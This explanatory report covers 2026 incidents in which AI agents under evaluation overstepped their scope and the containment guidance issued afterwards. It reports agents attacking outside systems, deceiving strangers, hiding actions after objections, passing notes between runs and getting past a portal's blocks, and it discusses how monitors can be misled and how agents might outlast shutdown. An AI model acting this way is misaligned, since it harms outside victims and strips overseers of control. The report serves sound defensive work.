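The most direct cause was that the agents were trying to finish a very hard task. In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could only succeed by going beyond the intended scope. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Better task checks would have removed one source of pressure to go out of scope, but probably would not have prevented every case.

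Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, compares such behaviour to a genie that grants a wish in an unexpected way, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*. The comparison fits an agent that misreads what its user wants, but it fits less well when an agent hides its actions after a stranger objects, because the objection was a sign that something was wrong.

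It is still unclear how far the agents understood that the people were real. In August, AISI described the evidence as mixed. It returned to the question on 23 October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. Anthropic's August assessment covered only the incidents in Irregular's environments, but the company said it planned to assess the AISI transcripts too. Whatever the agents understood, containment has to keep them away from real people, because they could harm someone knowingly or by mistake.

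### What AISI changed

AISI set out its planned changes on 4 August. On 1 October it followed up with *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on the security changes it had recently made and the work that remained. The August plan matches each change to a weakness in the July test:

| Area | In the July test | The change AISI set out |
| --- | --- | --- |
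| Internet access | Open | Fine-grained network controls in the cyber ranges |
| Risk decision | AISI relied on a judgement it had made for earlier models | Staff must actively justify internet access, which is no longer a default |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring caught the activity after three days | A purpose-built monitor watches each run and can flag or block actions |
| Task design | Some prompts made the task look impossible within the rules | Extra checks that the task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route |
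| Assumption about the model | AISI expected trained models not to target real people | Evaluators assume a capable model may exceed its remit, and limit in advance what it could do |

AISI opened the connection to make its evaluations more realistic, and the new network controls are meant to preserve that realism. A list of approved sites would not be enough if it included GitHub, where an agent could download useful tools but also deceive people. AISI also needs a rule like the one in METR's Hawk, which lets an agent download from a site but blocks most ways of posting to it.

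The change to risk decisions may be the most important, because AISI's original decision was not obviously wrong at the time. Models have since improved, and AISI admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a year-old decision was based on models that could complete tasks only about a sixth as long as current models can. Requiring staff to justify internet access should make such old decisions easier to notice. It would also help if each approval listed the models it covered and expired when a stronger one arrived.

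AISI's Inspect sandboxing toolkit already provided the basic tools to restrict access. The new assumption about models goes further than AISI's earlier advice on sandboxes, since the institute now accepts that containment should not depend on the model complying with its limits.

Evaluators can study dangerous behaviour without exposing outsiders by simulating them. On 28 September, AISI published an evaluation of how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempts unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains, the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had attempted in July. In the simulations, Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation, but evaluators can repeat the test many times without relying on an open-source maintainer to catch mistakes.

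### Live monitoring and later review

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, responded to the summer's incidents with a statement by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. The NCSC called for strong safeguards from the start, real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to unexpected events. It warned that relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

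Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, made the same point more generally, saying that no organisation should test without monitoring, or monitor without the ability to stop the test. He also thinks the circumstances of AISI's incident were so specific to testing that they are highly unlikely to recur in the real world. AISI, however, expects that such behaviour could become more common as capable models spread. Martin's rule makes sense either way, because the incidents have happened during testing.

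Reviewing the whole transcript after a run is still worthwhile, because the reviewer knows how the run ended, can compare it with other runs and can search the transcript again when new questions arise. AISI found most of the 19 actions this way and also decided to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

Live monitoring is harder because the monitor must assess a run that is still in progress. An agent that creates an account on a code-hosting site may be starting an attack or clumsily trying to get a tool. If the monitor waits until the purpose is clear, the agent may already have contacted someone, but intervening at the first ambiguous step will interrupt many harmless runs. How much this matters depends on how rare harmful runs are.

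### How many alarms would be true

Suppose a monitor had flagged all ten affected runs among AISI's 122 and wrongly flagged 5% of the 112 clean ones. It would have raised 5.6 false alarms on average, so about 64% of its alarms (10 of 15.6) would have been true.

If 3 runs in 141,000 were affected, a better monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of clean runs would still raise about 1,410 false alarms. Even if it caught all 3 affected runs, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be true. These numbers approximate Anthropic's July review. The review's three cases were spread over six runs, but using six instead of three raises the share of true alarms to only about 0.4%.

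In general, if a fraction *p* of runs is affected, the monitor catches a fraction *c* of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of clean runs, then

share of true alarms = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The second monitor wrongly flags clean runs at a fifth of the first monitor's rate, but its alarms are far less likely to be correct because clean runs outnumber affected ones by about 47,000 to 1. Half of its alarms would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one clean run in 47,000.

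AISI's own test shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If the 5% monitor is equally good on every model, its alarms mean quite different things depending on which model set them off:

| Runs | Affected | Clean | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 | 34 | 1.7 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 34 | 1.7 | 37% |
| Five other models | 0 | 44 | 2.2 | 0% |
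| All AISI runs | 10 | 112 | 5.6 | 64% |
| Larger example, 1% monitor | 3 | 140,997 | 1,410 | 0.2% |

An evaluator does not know these rates before testing a new model. Assuming that an alarm is false because earlier models behaved well would be risky, and AISI made a similar mistake about internet access.

The assumption that the monitor catches everything is also generous. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case. The calculation also counts it as a success when the monitor catches an affected run in its last hour, although most of the harm may have happened by then.

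### What this means for shutdown and human review

Human review quickly becomes time-consuming. If checking an alarm takes 15 minutes, AISI's 15.6 alarms would take about four hours, which one person could manage in a day. The 1,413 alarms in the larger example would take about 353 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. Spread over a year, this is about four alarms a day. If all the runs happened in the two or three days that Irregular usually gets before a model's release, a small team couldn't keep up.

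A reviewer who sees about 470 false alarms for each true one will also probably start to dismiss alarms, much as OpenAI's staff in June accepted suspicious scanning as part of a hacking test.

Even an alarm this unreliable can reasonably stop runs automatically, because it would interrupt few clean runs in both examples. AISI would have had to repeat or resume about 6 of its 112 clean runs, and the larger programme 1% of its runs. That modest disruption is worth accepting to keep an agent from attacking an outsider. The low share of true alarms is a reason not to treat an alarm as proof of misconduct, but it does not justify waiting for a person to confirm the alarm before stopping the run.

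It is better for the harness to cut the agent's network access and pause the run as soon as the alarm goes off, and for a person to decide afterwards whether to resume it. A paused agent cannot do further damage, so the reviewer has time to look properly. If a person has to confirm the alarm first, the agent keeps working during the review, and any backlog of false alarms makes that delay longer. An agent's first unsanctioned step may still get through before the monitor reacts, so the monitor should check the riskiest actions, such as posting to a public site, before they run.

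Pausing a run also makes the test more accurate than shutting it down. The runs that a monitor flags by mistake will often be those in which the agent tried something unusual, and they may include some of its best performances. Discarding them could make the model look less capable than it is. If the run is only paused, a reviewer who finds that the alarm was false can let it continue and keep its score. Some runs will fail during a long pause, for example because a connection to the target times out, and the evaluator will have to repeat those.

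Live monitors also need a much lower error rate per action than their false-alarm rate per run suggests, because a monitor that checks every action has many chances to be wrong in a single run. If a run has 1,000 actions and the monitor's errors are independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of clean runs means wrongly flagging no more than about one harmless action in 19,500. An error rate of one in 1,000 would interrupt 63% of clean runs.

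A second check can reduce the number of alarms that reach people. In the larger example, a second monitor that also wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs would cut the 1,410 false alarms to about 14 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's. But two language models that read the same transcript may well make the same mistakes, especially if the agent's messages mislead them. Combining different kinds of evidence is safer, such as by having one monitor read the agent's actions and another look only at network traffic.

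In the second stage of Anthropic's wider search, Claude read 9.2 million transcripts. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have had 92,000 false positives to check. A search of that size may need a third stage, even if the second works well.

Tighter network controls also make monitoring easier. On an open network, the monitor has to judge which of an agent's many outside contacts are acceptable. If the network allows only downloads from a few sites, far fewer harmless actions look suspicious, and any attempt to connect elsewhere is a clear warning sign. AISI's first two changes therefore depend on each other, and adding a monitor to an open network would be a poor substitute for making both changes.

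### What has resumed and what remains

On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a resumption, after the US government had blocked testers outside the US from getting such models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The announcement was about which models AISI could obtain and does not show that the cyber ranges halted in July were running again with internet access.

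In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model behind 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's incident. AISI therefore could not check for itself at that point whether the newer model would do the same.

Narayan also said the NCSC, AISI and a government department would jointly develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, and announced amendments to a cyber security bill. This work could fill a gap in AISI's August plan, which focuses on preventing and detecting misconduct and includes less on cleaning up after an agent has reached other people's systems.

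As of August, AISI planned to have METR independently review its account of the incident and was still working out the review's scope. The review would be most useful if it covered the new environment as well as the July transcripts, because AISI had also considered its previous arrangements acceptable until an agent's actions showed that they weren't.

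## The US key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published advice for any organisation that trains or evaluates highly capable agents, whereas AISI's new rules bind only its own staff. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the advice the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

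The ten practices are voluntary and mainly concern agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, so the advice fits cyber evaluations well.

The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order requires them to do so in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Russian news article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) identifies the order as number 14434. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, now appears as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

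| Stage | Practices |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Stopping the activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before a restart |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public |

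Most of this is established security practice. The agencies built on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general catalogue of security measures, and on SP 800-61, its guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. Those documents mostly help an organisation deal with intruders, whereas in an AI evaluation the organisation itself started the agent that causes the trouble, and often told it to hack.

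### Control incidents and near misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may set the limits of the task or let people oversee the agent, and they may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

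Under this definition, an incident doesn't have to affect an outsider, so OpenAI had one by early July 2026, when agents took over its package server days before breaking into Hugging Face. The word "implicit" also matters, because although AISI's prompt did not forbid its agents from deceiving strangers, any reasonable reading of the task ruled that out.

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An internet connection left open by mistake would qualify even if no agent had used it. Near misses are worth recording because harmful runs are rare, and an evaluator who counted only incidents might not learn of an open connection until an agent had broken into something.

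The agencies do not treat actions that an outside attacker caused as the primary cause of a control incident, because they consider those actions instructed. An attacker can hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page (prompt injection), or plant a backdoor in the model so that a particular signal makes it misbehave.

The exclusion makes sense because the two problems need different remedies. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. If an agent obeyed a hidden message, the operator needs to find the attacker and control what the agent reads, but if it went outside its scope without one, the operator needs to examine its training, instructions and containment. Counting both together would also make it hard to tell how often agents misbehave unprompted.

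Some events belong in both categories. Applied to a few examples, the definitions give these results:

| Event | Category |
| --- | --- |
| Agents take over a server inside the evaluator's own network | Control incident |
| An agent leaves its scope and breaks into another company's system | Control incident, and a cybersecurity incident for that company |
| An agent makes an unauthorised payment | Control incident, but not necessarily a cybersecurity incident |
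| A test environment is open to the internet by mistake, but no agent uses the connection | Near miss |
| An agent leaks data because it followed an attacker's hidden instructions | Cybersecurity incident |

Staff may need days to find out whether an agent read a hidden instruction, so they should stop the agent first and classify the event later.

NSA (2026) described the term more loosely in its press release, as significant actions with real-world impacts that fall outside the user's intent. That description could exclude a takeover confined to the evaluator's own network and include an action caused by prompt injection. Contracts that use the term should copy the definition from the guidance itself.

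### Prepare

The first technical control is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the information, systems and tools that its task requires. This limits the access an agent can misuse. AISI's agents needed to download tools for their task, but they didn't need to post on GitHub.

The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. Each run gets fresh machines, which the evaluator destroys afterwards, and agents can communicate only through intended channels. This would have helped in OpenAI's test, where agents left each other notes on a shared server. It would not have been enough in AISI's test, because the agents left accounts and messages on public websites that AISI couldn't wipe.

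The agencies advise restricting network access to a strict allowlist where possible, with all permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway. This addresses the open connections at AISI and Irregular, but the gateway can have flaws of its own, as OpenAI's package server did. People and AI systems should therefore test the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them. The agencies advise using AI systems for this only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, since an agent told to break out of a sandbox may succeed. They leave how to test critical systems to future work.

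Operators should also map how an agent could keep running, or regain access, after a shutdown. The agencies are most concerned about agents copying a model's weights or running the model where nobody monitors it. An agent that had copied its own weights to another company's server could survive a shutdown.

The agencies advise operators to write a policy that matches likely scenarios to responses, and to automate those responses. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether suspicious scanning was a reason to stop a test, and concluded that it wasn't. A written rule would have left less to their judgement. The agencies also recommend severity scores, drills, independent auditors and a channel through which outsiders can report that an agent has reached them.

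The organisation assesses the risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and starts only if senior leaders are satisfied. It does the same before resuming work after a stop. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July with the package server still connected, a sign-off would have given a senior person the chance to ask what had changed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that one assessment can cover several runs. That saves work, but an organisation could then repeat AISI's mistake of relying on a judgement about earlier models. A careful organisation would reassess whenever it changes the model or the network.

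A hypothetical evaluator that follows this advice wants to test an unreleased model on a simulated company network, in 200 runs, 20 at a time. It allows traffic to two destinations, the model's interface and a server with saved copies of software packages. Each run gets fresh machines and short-lived keys. The prompt lists the systems the agent may attack and tells it not to contact any others, and a senior manager approves the plan. But the gateway still has a rule from an earlier test that allows traffic to a block of addresses not on the list.

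### Detect

A monitor can't recognise a violation until someone has defined what is allowed, so the operator first sets out each agent's intended boundary and scope. The agencies then recommend monitoring four layers, each of which gives different evidence:

- **Model:** the agent's reasoning and outputs may reveal a plan before it acts.
- **Harness:** tool calls and their results show what the agent tried to do.
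- **Host:** the machine's own records show programs and file changes that the harness may have missed.
- **Network:** traffic records show which addresses the agent reached, whatever it wrote about them.

One layer can catch what another misses. A network monitor could have caught Mythos 5's attack in Irregular's environment, but a monitor of the model's reasoning would have missed it. If an agent uses a permitted website to deceive someone, a network monitor may detect nothing wrong, but a monitor of the agent's outputs could catch it.

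Canaries help detect agents that have already escaped. The operator plants them outside the agent's boundary, where the agent has no legitimate reason to go. An alarm from a well-placed canary is therefore much more likely to be true than one from a monitor that has to distinguish real attacks from those that are part of the exercise. However, an agent can escape without touching a canary.

The fourth practice is to distrust the monitors. Agents must not be able to reach them or change their logs. This danger arose at OpenAI, where agents obtained secrets belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. If the monitor is a language model, the agent's text may also contain instructions meant to mislead it, so the agencies advise treating everything the monitor reads as a possible attack. People and AI systems should test the monitors as well as the barriers.

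In the hypothetical evaluation, the agent in run 31 has trouble reaching its target and starts trying other addresses. One belongs to a small company unrelated to the test. The old gateway rule lets the connection through, and the agent logs in with a password the company had left exposed. A network monitor compares each destination with the approved list, which the evaluator stores separately from the gateway's rules, and raises an alarm within a minute. If the monitor had taken its list from the gateway, it would have treated the connection as approved and raised no alarm.

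If the gateway had blocked the connection, the event would have been a near miss at most, but still a useful warning that the target was hard to reach and that the agent would look elsewhere.

### Respond

The agencies want the affected run shut down automatically and similar agents paused. OpenAI took hours to start its shutdown after the alert on 19 July, and agents read many of its secrets in the meantime. The Vanguard USA reports that shutdown policies should also cover failed controls and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. A run that nobody can observe is then treated as unsafe, so an agent gains nothing by disabling the monitor.

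A password that an agent has copied still works after the agent is stopped. Another agent may have it, or the first may have left it somewhere online. So the operator has to revoke every credential the agent obtained, rebuild the compromised systems, and look for backdoors and hidden communication channels. The agencies also advise checking similar agents for comparable control failures, since one repair may not be enough, as OpenAI found with its package server.

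Before rebuilding anything, staff need to save as much of the model's weights, the test environment and the logs as the investigation requires. The logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant, and should include actions the system rejected. These show what the agent tried before it found something that worked, and may show how long it had been trying.

People then verify the key facts, with help from AI models outside the original model's family, because related models may share blind spots or be misled by the same explanation. Anthropic had Claude review millions of Claude's own transcripts. That was probably the only practical way to search so many, but a model from another developer would have been a useful check.

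Saving so much evidence creates legal problems. Transcripts can contain personal data and other companies' passwords. National Law Review advises organisations to reconcile the practices with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. It also notes that the agencies do not address legal privilege, which can keep the findings of a lawyer's investigation out of court. Lawyers may therefore want to control the investigation, which could slow the evidence sharing that the agencies later recommend.

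In the hypothetical case, the harness pauses run 31 and the 19 others in progress. Staff save the transcripts, the machines and the gateway's rules, then revoke every key they had given to the agents. They can't revoke the password that the agent used, because it belongs to the outside company. They search the network logs and find no unlisted connections in the first 30 runs. They also check other tests that use the same gateway.

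### Recover

Practice 7 is to verify containment before restarting any agents. Staff rebuild the environment from versions they know to be clean, including the weights, the harness code and the tool settings. They patch or report any flaw the agent exploited. They then confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work. These steps address failures at OpenAI, which restarted its tests behind a server that was still vulnerable, and at Irregular, which trusted settings that did not match the real network.

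The agencies also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Replaying the recorded actions is better than asking the model to do the task again, because the model may act differently the second time. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that this variation makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov. A replay can show only that the controls stop the original sequence of actions. OpenAI's expanded monitoring passed such a test, but in September another model still reached the internet before anyone could stop it.

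If the incident happened during training, the agencies want recovery procedures that do not reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model could learn to stop breaking the rules, but it could also learn to keep breaking them without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Finally, the organisation records its decision to restart, the remaining risk it has accepted, and what it learned, so a later investigator can see who knew what.

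The hypothetical evaluator deletes the old gateway rule and rebuilds the gateway from a reviewed configuration. It replays run 31's recorded commands with a dummy server in place of the company's, so the test can't harm the company again. The gateway blocks the connection, which shows that the first barrier works but gives the network monitor nothing to detect. Staff therefore repeat the replay in a sealed copy of the environment with the block switched off, and check that the monitor raises an alarm and the harness pauses the run. They also fix the target that the agent couldn't reach. The senior manager approves the restart.

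### Report

The agencies advise organisations to start reporting during an incident, before recovery is complete. Practice 8 is to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including systems it used only to reach another target. The operator should give the affected parties' security staff a timeline and transcripts, and share lessons with the model's developer and the companies that supplied the test or its infrastructure. Irregular's clients needed this kind of warning because the fault Anthropic found affected them too.

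Practice 9 covers reporting to the government. An organisation first meets any legal duties to report, which are still limited. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. NIST, NSA and CISA then invite voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. An ordinary security report might record only that someone used a stolen password, but other evaluators would learn more from knowing why the agent looked for it.

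The last practice is to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The agencies allow discretion because an early account may expose an unfixed flaw, but a company can also use that discretion to delay embarrassing news.

In the hypothetical case, the evaluator calls the small company on the day of the incident and tells it which password the agent used, when the agent logged in and what it did there. The company changes the password and checks its own records to verify the evaluator's account. The evaluator also informs the model's developer and sends a voluntary report to CAISI and the NSA. Once the company has secured its server, the evaluator publishes a short account that leaves out the company's name.

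### The missing identity layer and the victims

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, made the most detailed criticism in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (TechRadar, 3 December). Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and thinks the real number is probably over 80. About half of these incidents reached an outside party. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but none of those victims was doing either at the time.

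Parnes also objects that the four monitoring layers don't include identity, meaning the accounts, keys, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other systems. When an agent logs in to a cloud service, the service keeps its own record of which account logged in and what it did. The agent usually can't edit that record, so it is a good check on what the agent reports.

This objection is partly right. The agencies don't give credentials their own layer in monitoring, but they do address them when they discuss preparation and response. They recommend least privilege and credential management, and they want operators to revoke any credentials an agent obtained. ExecutiveGov notes that they also refer to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens.

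The summer's incidents suggest that this gap matters. OpenAI and Hugging Face realized they were investigating the same attack because both were looking at the same stolen credentials. Participants in NIST's May workshop had also asked for better governance of the accounts and permissions that agents use. An evaluator can easily add a fifth layer by collecting login records from every service the agent can reach and raising an alarm when a test credential appears anywhere unexpected.

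The complaint about victims is stronger for response than for notification. Practice 8 clearly covers outsiders, and the channel for incoming reports lets them reach the operator. However, the advice to revoke credentials covers only credentials that the organisation controls. The hypothetical company had to change its own password, and it could do so only after someone had alerted it.

Notification has often been slow. Parnes reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. A victim notified on day 84 would have six days to save the earliest records, and one notified after four months would have lost about the first month of records. Parnes therefore advises companies to keep logs longer and to put notification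 terms in their contracts with AI vendors. Such terms would not have helped most victims of the summer's testing, who had no contract with the evaluator.

Parnes also criticises the exclusion of prompt injection. It makes no difference to a victim whether an attacker misled the agent or the agent acted unprompted. But the exclusion only decides what counts as a control incident. Anyone can still treat the event as a cybersecurity incident, as Parnes advises victims to do.

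Parnes works for a security vendor, which could benefit if companies buy more monitoring, but the point about independent login records is still sound. The broader complaint is effectively a request for a second document, because a company that only uses AI agents, or is only affected by them, needs different advice from one that tests them. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, and NSA encourages everyone who uses AI to adopt them, but few ordinary companies could preserve a model's weights or restart its training.

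### Task Group 8 and NIST's plans

Members of Task Group 8, part of the consortium through which NIST works with industry and researchers, gave the agencies feedback on the practices. The group focuses on what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. NIST also drew on CAISSI's experience of securely testing advanced models and their safeguards.

The work began in July 2025, when the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to make AI part of established incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop on 14 May, explains that the aim was to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail. More than 400 people took part in the workshop. Participants were already worried, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, that agents could fail faster than people could react.

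NIST published the workshop's findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. The report summarizes participants' views and lists planned work, so it contains no requirements. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST says in the report that it still plans to convene Task Group 8 and to write a separate document on agents that exceed their scope during training and evaluation. The key practices fit that description, and the group's members had already commented on them by 2 November, so NIST probably wrote this part of the report before October.

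The main item on the road map is a revision of SP 800-61, which security teams already use for ordinary incidents. NIST is considering two parts:

- **Part A** would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems.
- **Part B**, which is less certain, would cover harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions.

Part B could matter more for containment, because an agent can leave its scope without being attacked. If NIST wrote Part B, an ordinary company could find advice on a misbehaving agent in the same guide it uses for a data breach. Otherwise, it would have to adapt practices written mainly for AI developers and evaluators.

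NIST also plans to create a community where organisations can compare incidents and practise responding to them. Other projects concern logging, information sharing and ways to trace what an AI system did. The logging work may lead to changes in SP 800-92, NIST's log management guide, which could address some of Parnes's concerns about evidence. Workshop participants said that keeping prompts and outputs for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them, and the logging work will have to deal with this.

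The key practices also leave the agencies to develop severity scores for control incidents and to work out how AI systems can safely test the controls around critical systems. Until there is a common scale, evaluators could score the same event quite differently, and voluntary reports will be hard to compare. NIST has set no deadlines for the work on its road map.

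## Australia's guidance on securing AI testing environments

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, released *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026, four weeks after the US agencies published their practices. The advice is voluntary, like the US practices, but ASD wrote it specifically for testing the cyber capabilities of AI and lists small and medium businesses among the intended readers.

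### What the guidance covers

ASD's guidance covers tests that measure how capable a model is at hacking, and trials of agents that an organisation may want to use in its own cyber defence. It focuses on higher-risk tests of both kinds, where the agent can run code or has access to tools, credentials or networks, or where someone has reduced the model's safeguards. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a company that tests an ordinary commercial agent with command-line access is within scope even if all the safeguards are on.

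The guidance does not cover production environments, the live systems that an organisation depends on. The Australian Signals Directorate covers those in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote in May 2026 with five agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand). The May guidance also gives more detail on several controls that matter in testing.

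ASD wrote the November guidance primarily for the senior leaders who authorise tests, such as chief information security officers. This is sensible because some risks come from decisions that engineers can't correct by configuring the sandbox properly. UK AISI's agents, for example, had open internet access because the institute had accepted the risk.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) defines a testing harness as "the controls, tooling, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure" used to manage, constrain, observe and evaluate an agent during a test. This is broader than the usual meaning because it includes the network gateway and the approval process as well as the software around the model. In July, ASD (2026) had used "harness" for the software that helps models plan, use tools, check their results and work together. That kind of harness makes an agent more capable rather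 than restraining it, so a company whose supplier promises "a secure harness" should ask which kind the supplier means.

In its July update, ASD wrote that a good harness can matter as much as the model, and that mid-tier models in a capable harness can match the best ones. This matters for containment because a leader who approves a test on the grounds that the model is fairly weak could badly underestimate the risk. A new harness should require a new approval, just as a new model does.

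### The Services Australia incident

Seven weeks before ASD published the guidance, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. The site, run by Services Australia, publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

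The Paypers' *Australia probes OpenAI over AI agent health site breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. Business Today's *OpenAI AI agent bypassed restrictions on Australian government health website* mentions "training exercises", but describes their purpose as evaluation. The agent's task was to research Australian spending on medicines, and it had not been told to hack anything.

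The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent found ways around the restrictions and obtained public and non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the material the agent obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives most of the dates:

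| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing misbehaviour by its models |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia mailbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia notifies ASD |
| 23 September | Albanese discusses the breach with reporters in New York |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to report it. Better monitoring could have led to earlier detection, and a notification deadline to earlier reporting. The Paypers reports that Albanese accused the company of holding the information for nearly three months, but OpenAI says it had known about the breach for only one month before reporting it.

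The government's own systems did not detect the intrusion, and Services Australia took five days to pass on OpenAI's email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra.

Three other Australian agencies may also have been affected. According to The Paypers, the broadcaster ABC News reported that AI agents may have used a German wiki to leave notes for later hacks, including a note about the national health statistics agency. OpenAI has not said whether the events were connected. If they were, the agents shared information between runs through an outside website, as UK AISI's agents did in July.

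Read literally, ASD's guidance would not cover the test that caused this breach, because researching medicine spending is not a cyber capability assessment. But the agent had tools and a live network connection, the features that concern ASD. Organisations would do well to apply the guidance to any test with those features, whatever the test is meant to measure.

### The controls in a company trial

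A hypothetical freight company with 300 employees wants to know whether an AI agent can find weaknesses in its network before criminals do. Its security team plans to copy 40 servers into a separate environment and let a commercial agent attack the copies for a week. A supplier runs the agent's model on its own computers.

**Threat modelling.** ASD's first key action is to work out how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The copied network is itself an obvious danger, because a faithful copy contains real passwords, the addresses of real suppliers, and scheduled jobs that send data to real customers. Even an invented name can match a real website, as one did in Irregular's test, and a copied network contains many real names.

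The environment should have no route to the company's live network or the internet. The supplier hosts the model, so the harness needs one connection to it, and that connection should run outside the sandbox. An engineer then has to check from inside the sandbox that nothing else is reachable. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advised keeping agents in enclaves from which they cannot write to the logs.

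**Limited permissions.** The company could start the agent with an ordinary employee's account, since an intruder might well begin with a stolen one. Under the May guidance, organisations should stop agents from changing their own privileges. That rule does not suit this trial, because the agent's goal may be to gain administrator access. The company can let the agent take over machines inside the copy as long as nothing it gains there works anywhere else.

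ASD recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. Expiry limits the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed. A one-hour key stolen at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a password that changes every 90 days. Revocation helps once someone notices the theft, but the May guidance warns that some systems check permissions only at startup, so they may keep allowing access after an operator withdraws it.

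The September 2026 edition of the Information Security Manual (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) added a control against sharing application credentials between testing and production. A copied network breaks this rule once it is running because it has the same credentials as the original. The freight company therefore has to replace every password and key in the copy before the agent starts.

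**Monitoring and human oversight.** ASD lists monitoring and human oversight among the main considerations for a test. The May guidance recommends several independent monitors that compare the agent's reports with system logs. It also recommends human approval before serious mistakes become possible, including before an agent sends traffic out of the network. The people running the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the freight company's trial, approving every attack on the copy would take too long, but any request to reach an outside system should wait for a person's approval.

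The May guidance suggests monitoring for departures from an agent's normal behaviour. This works poorly in cyber evaluations, because an agent on its first trial has no record of normal behaviour and is expected to carry out attacks.

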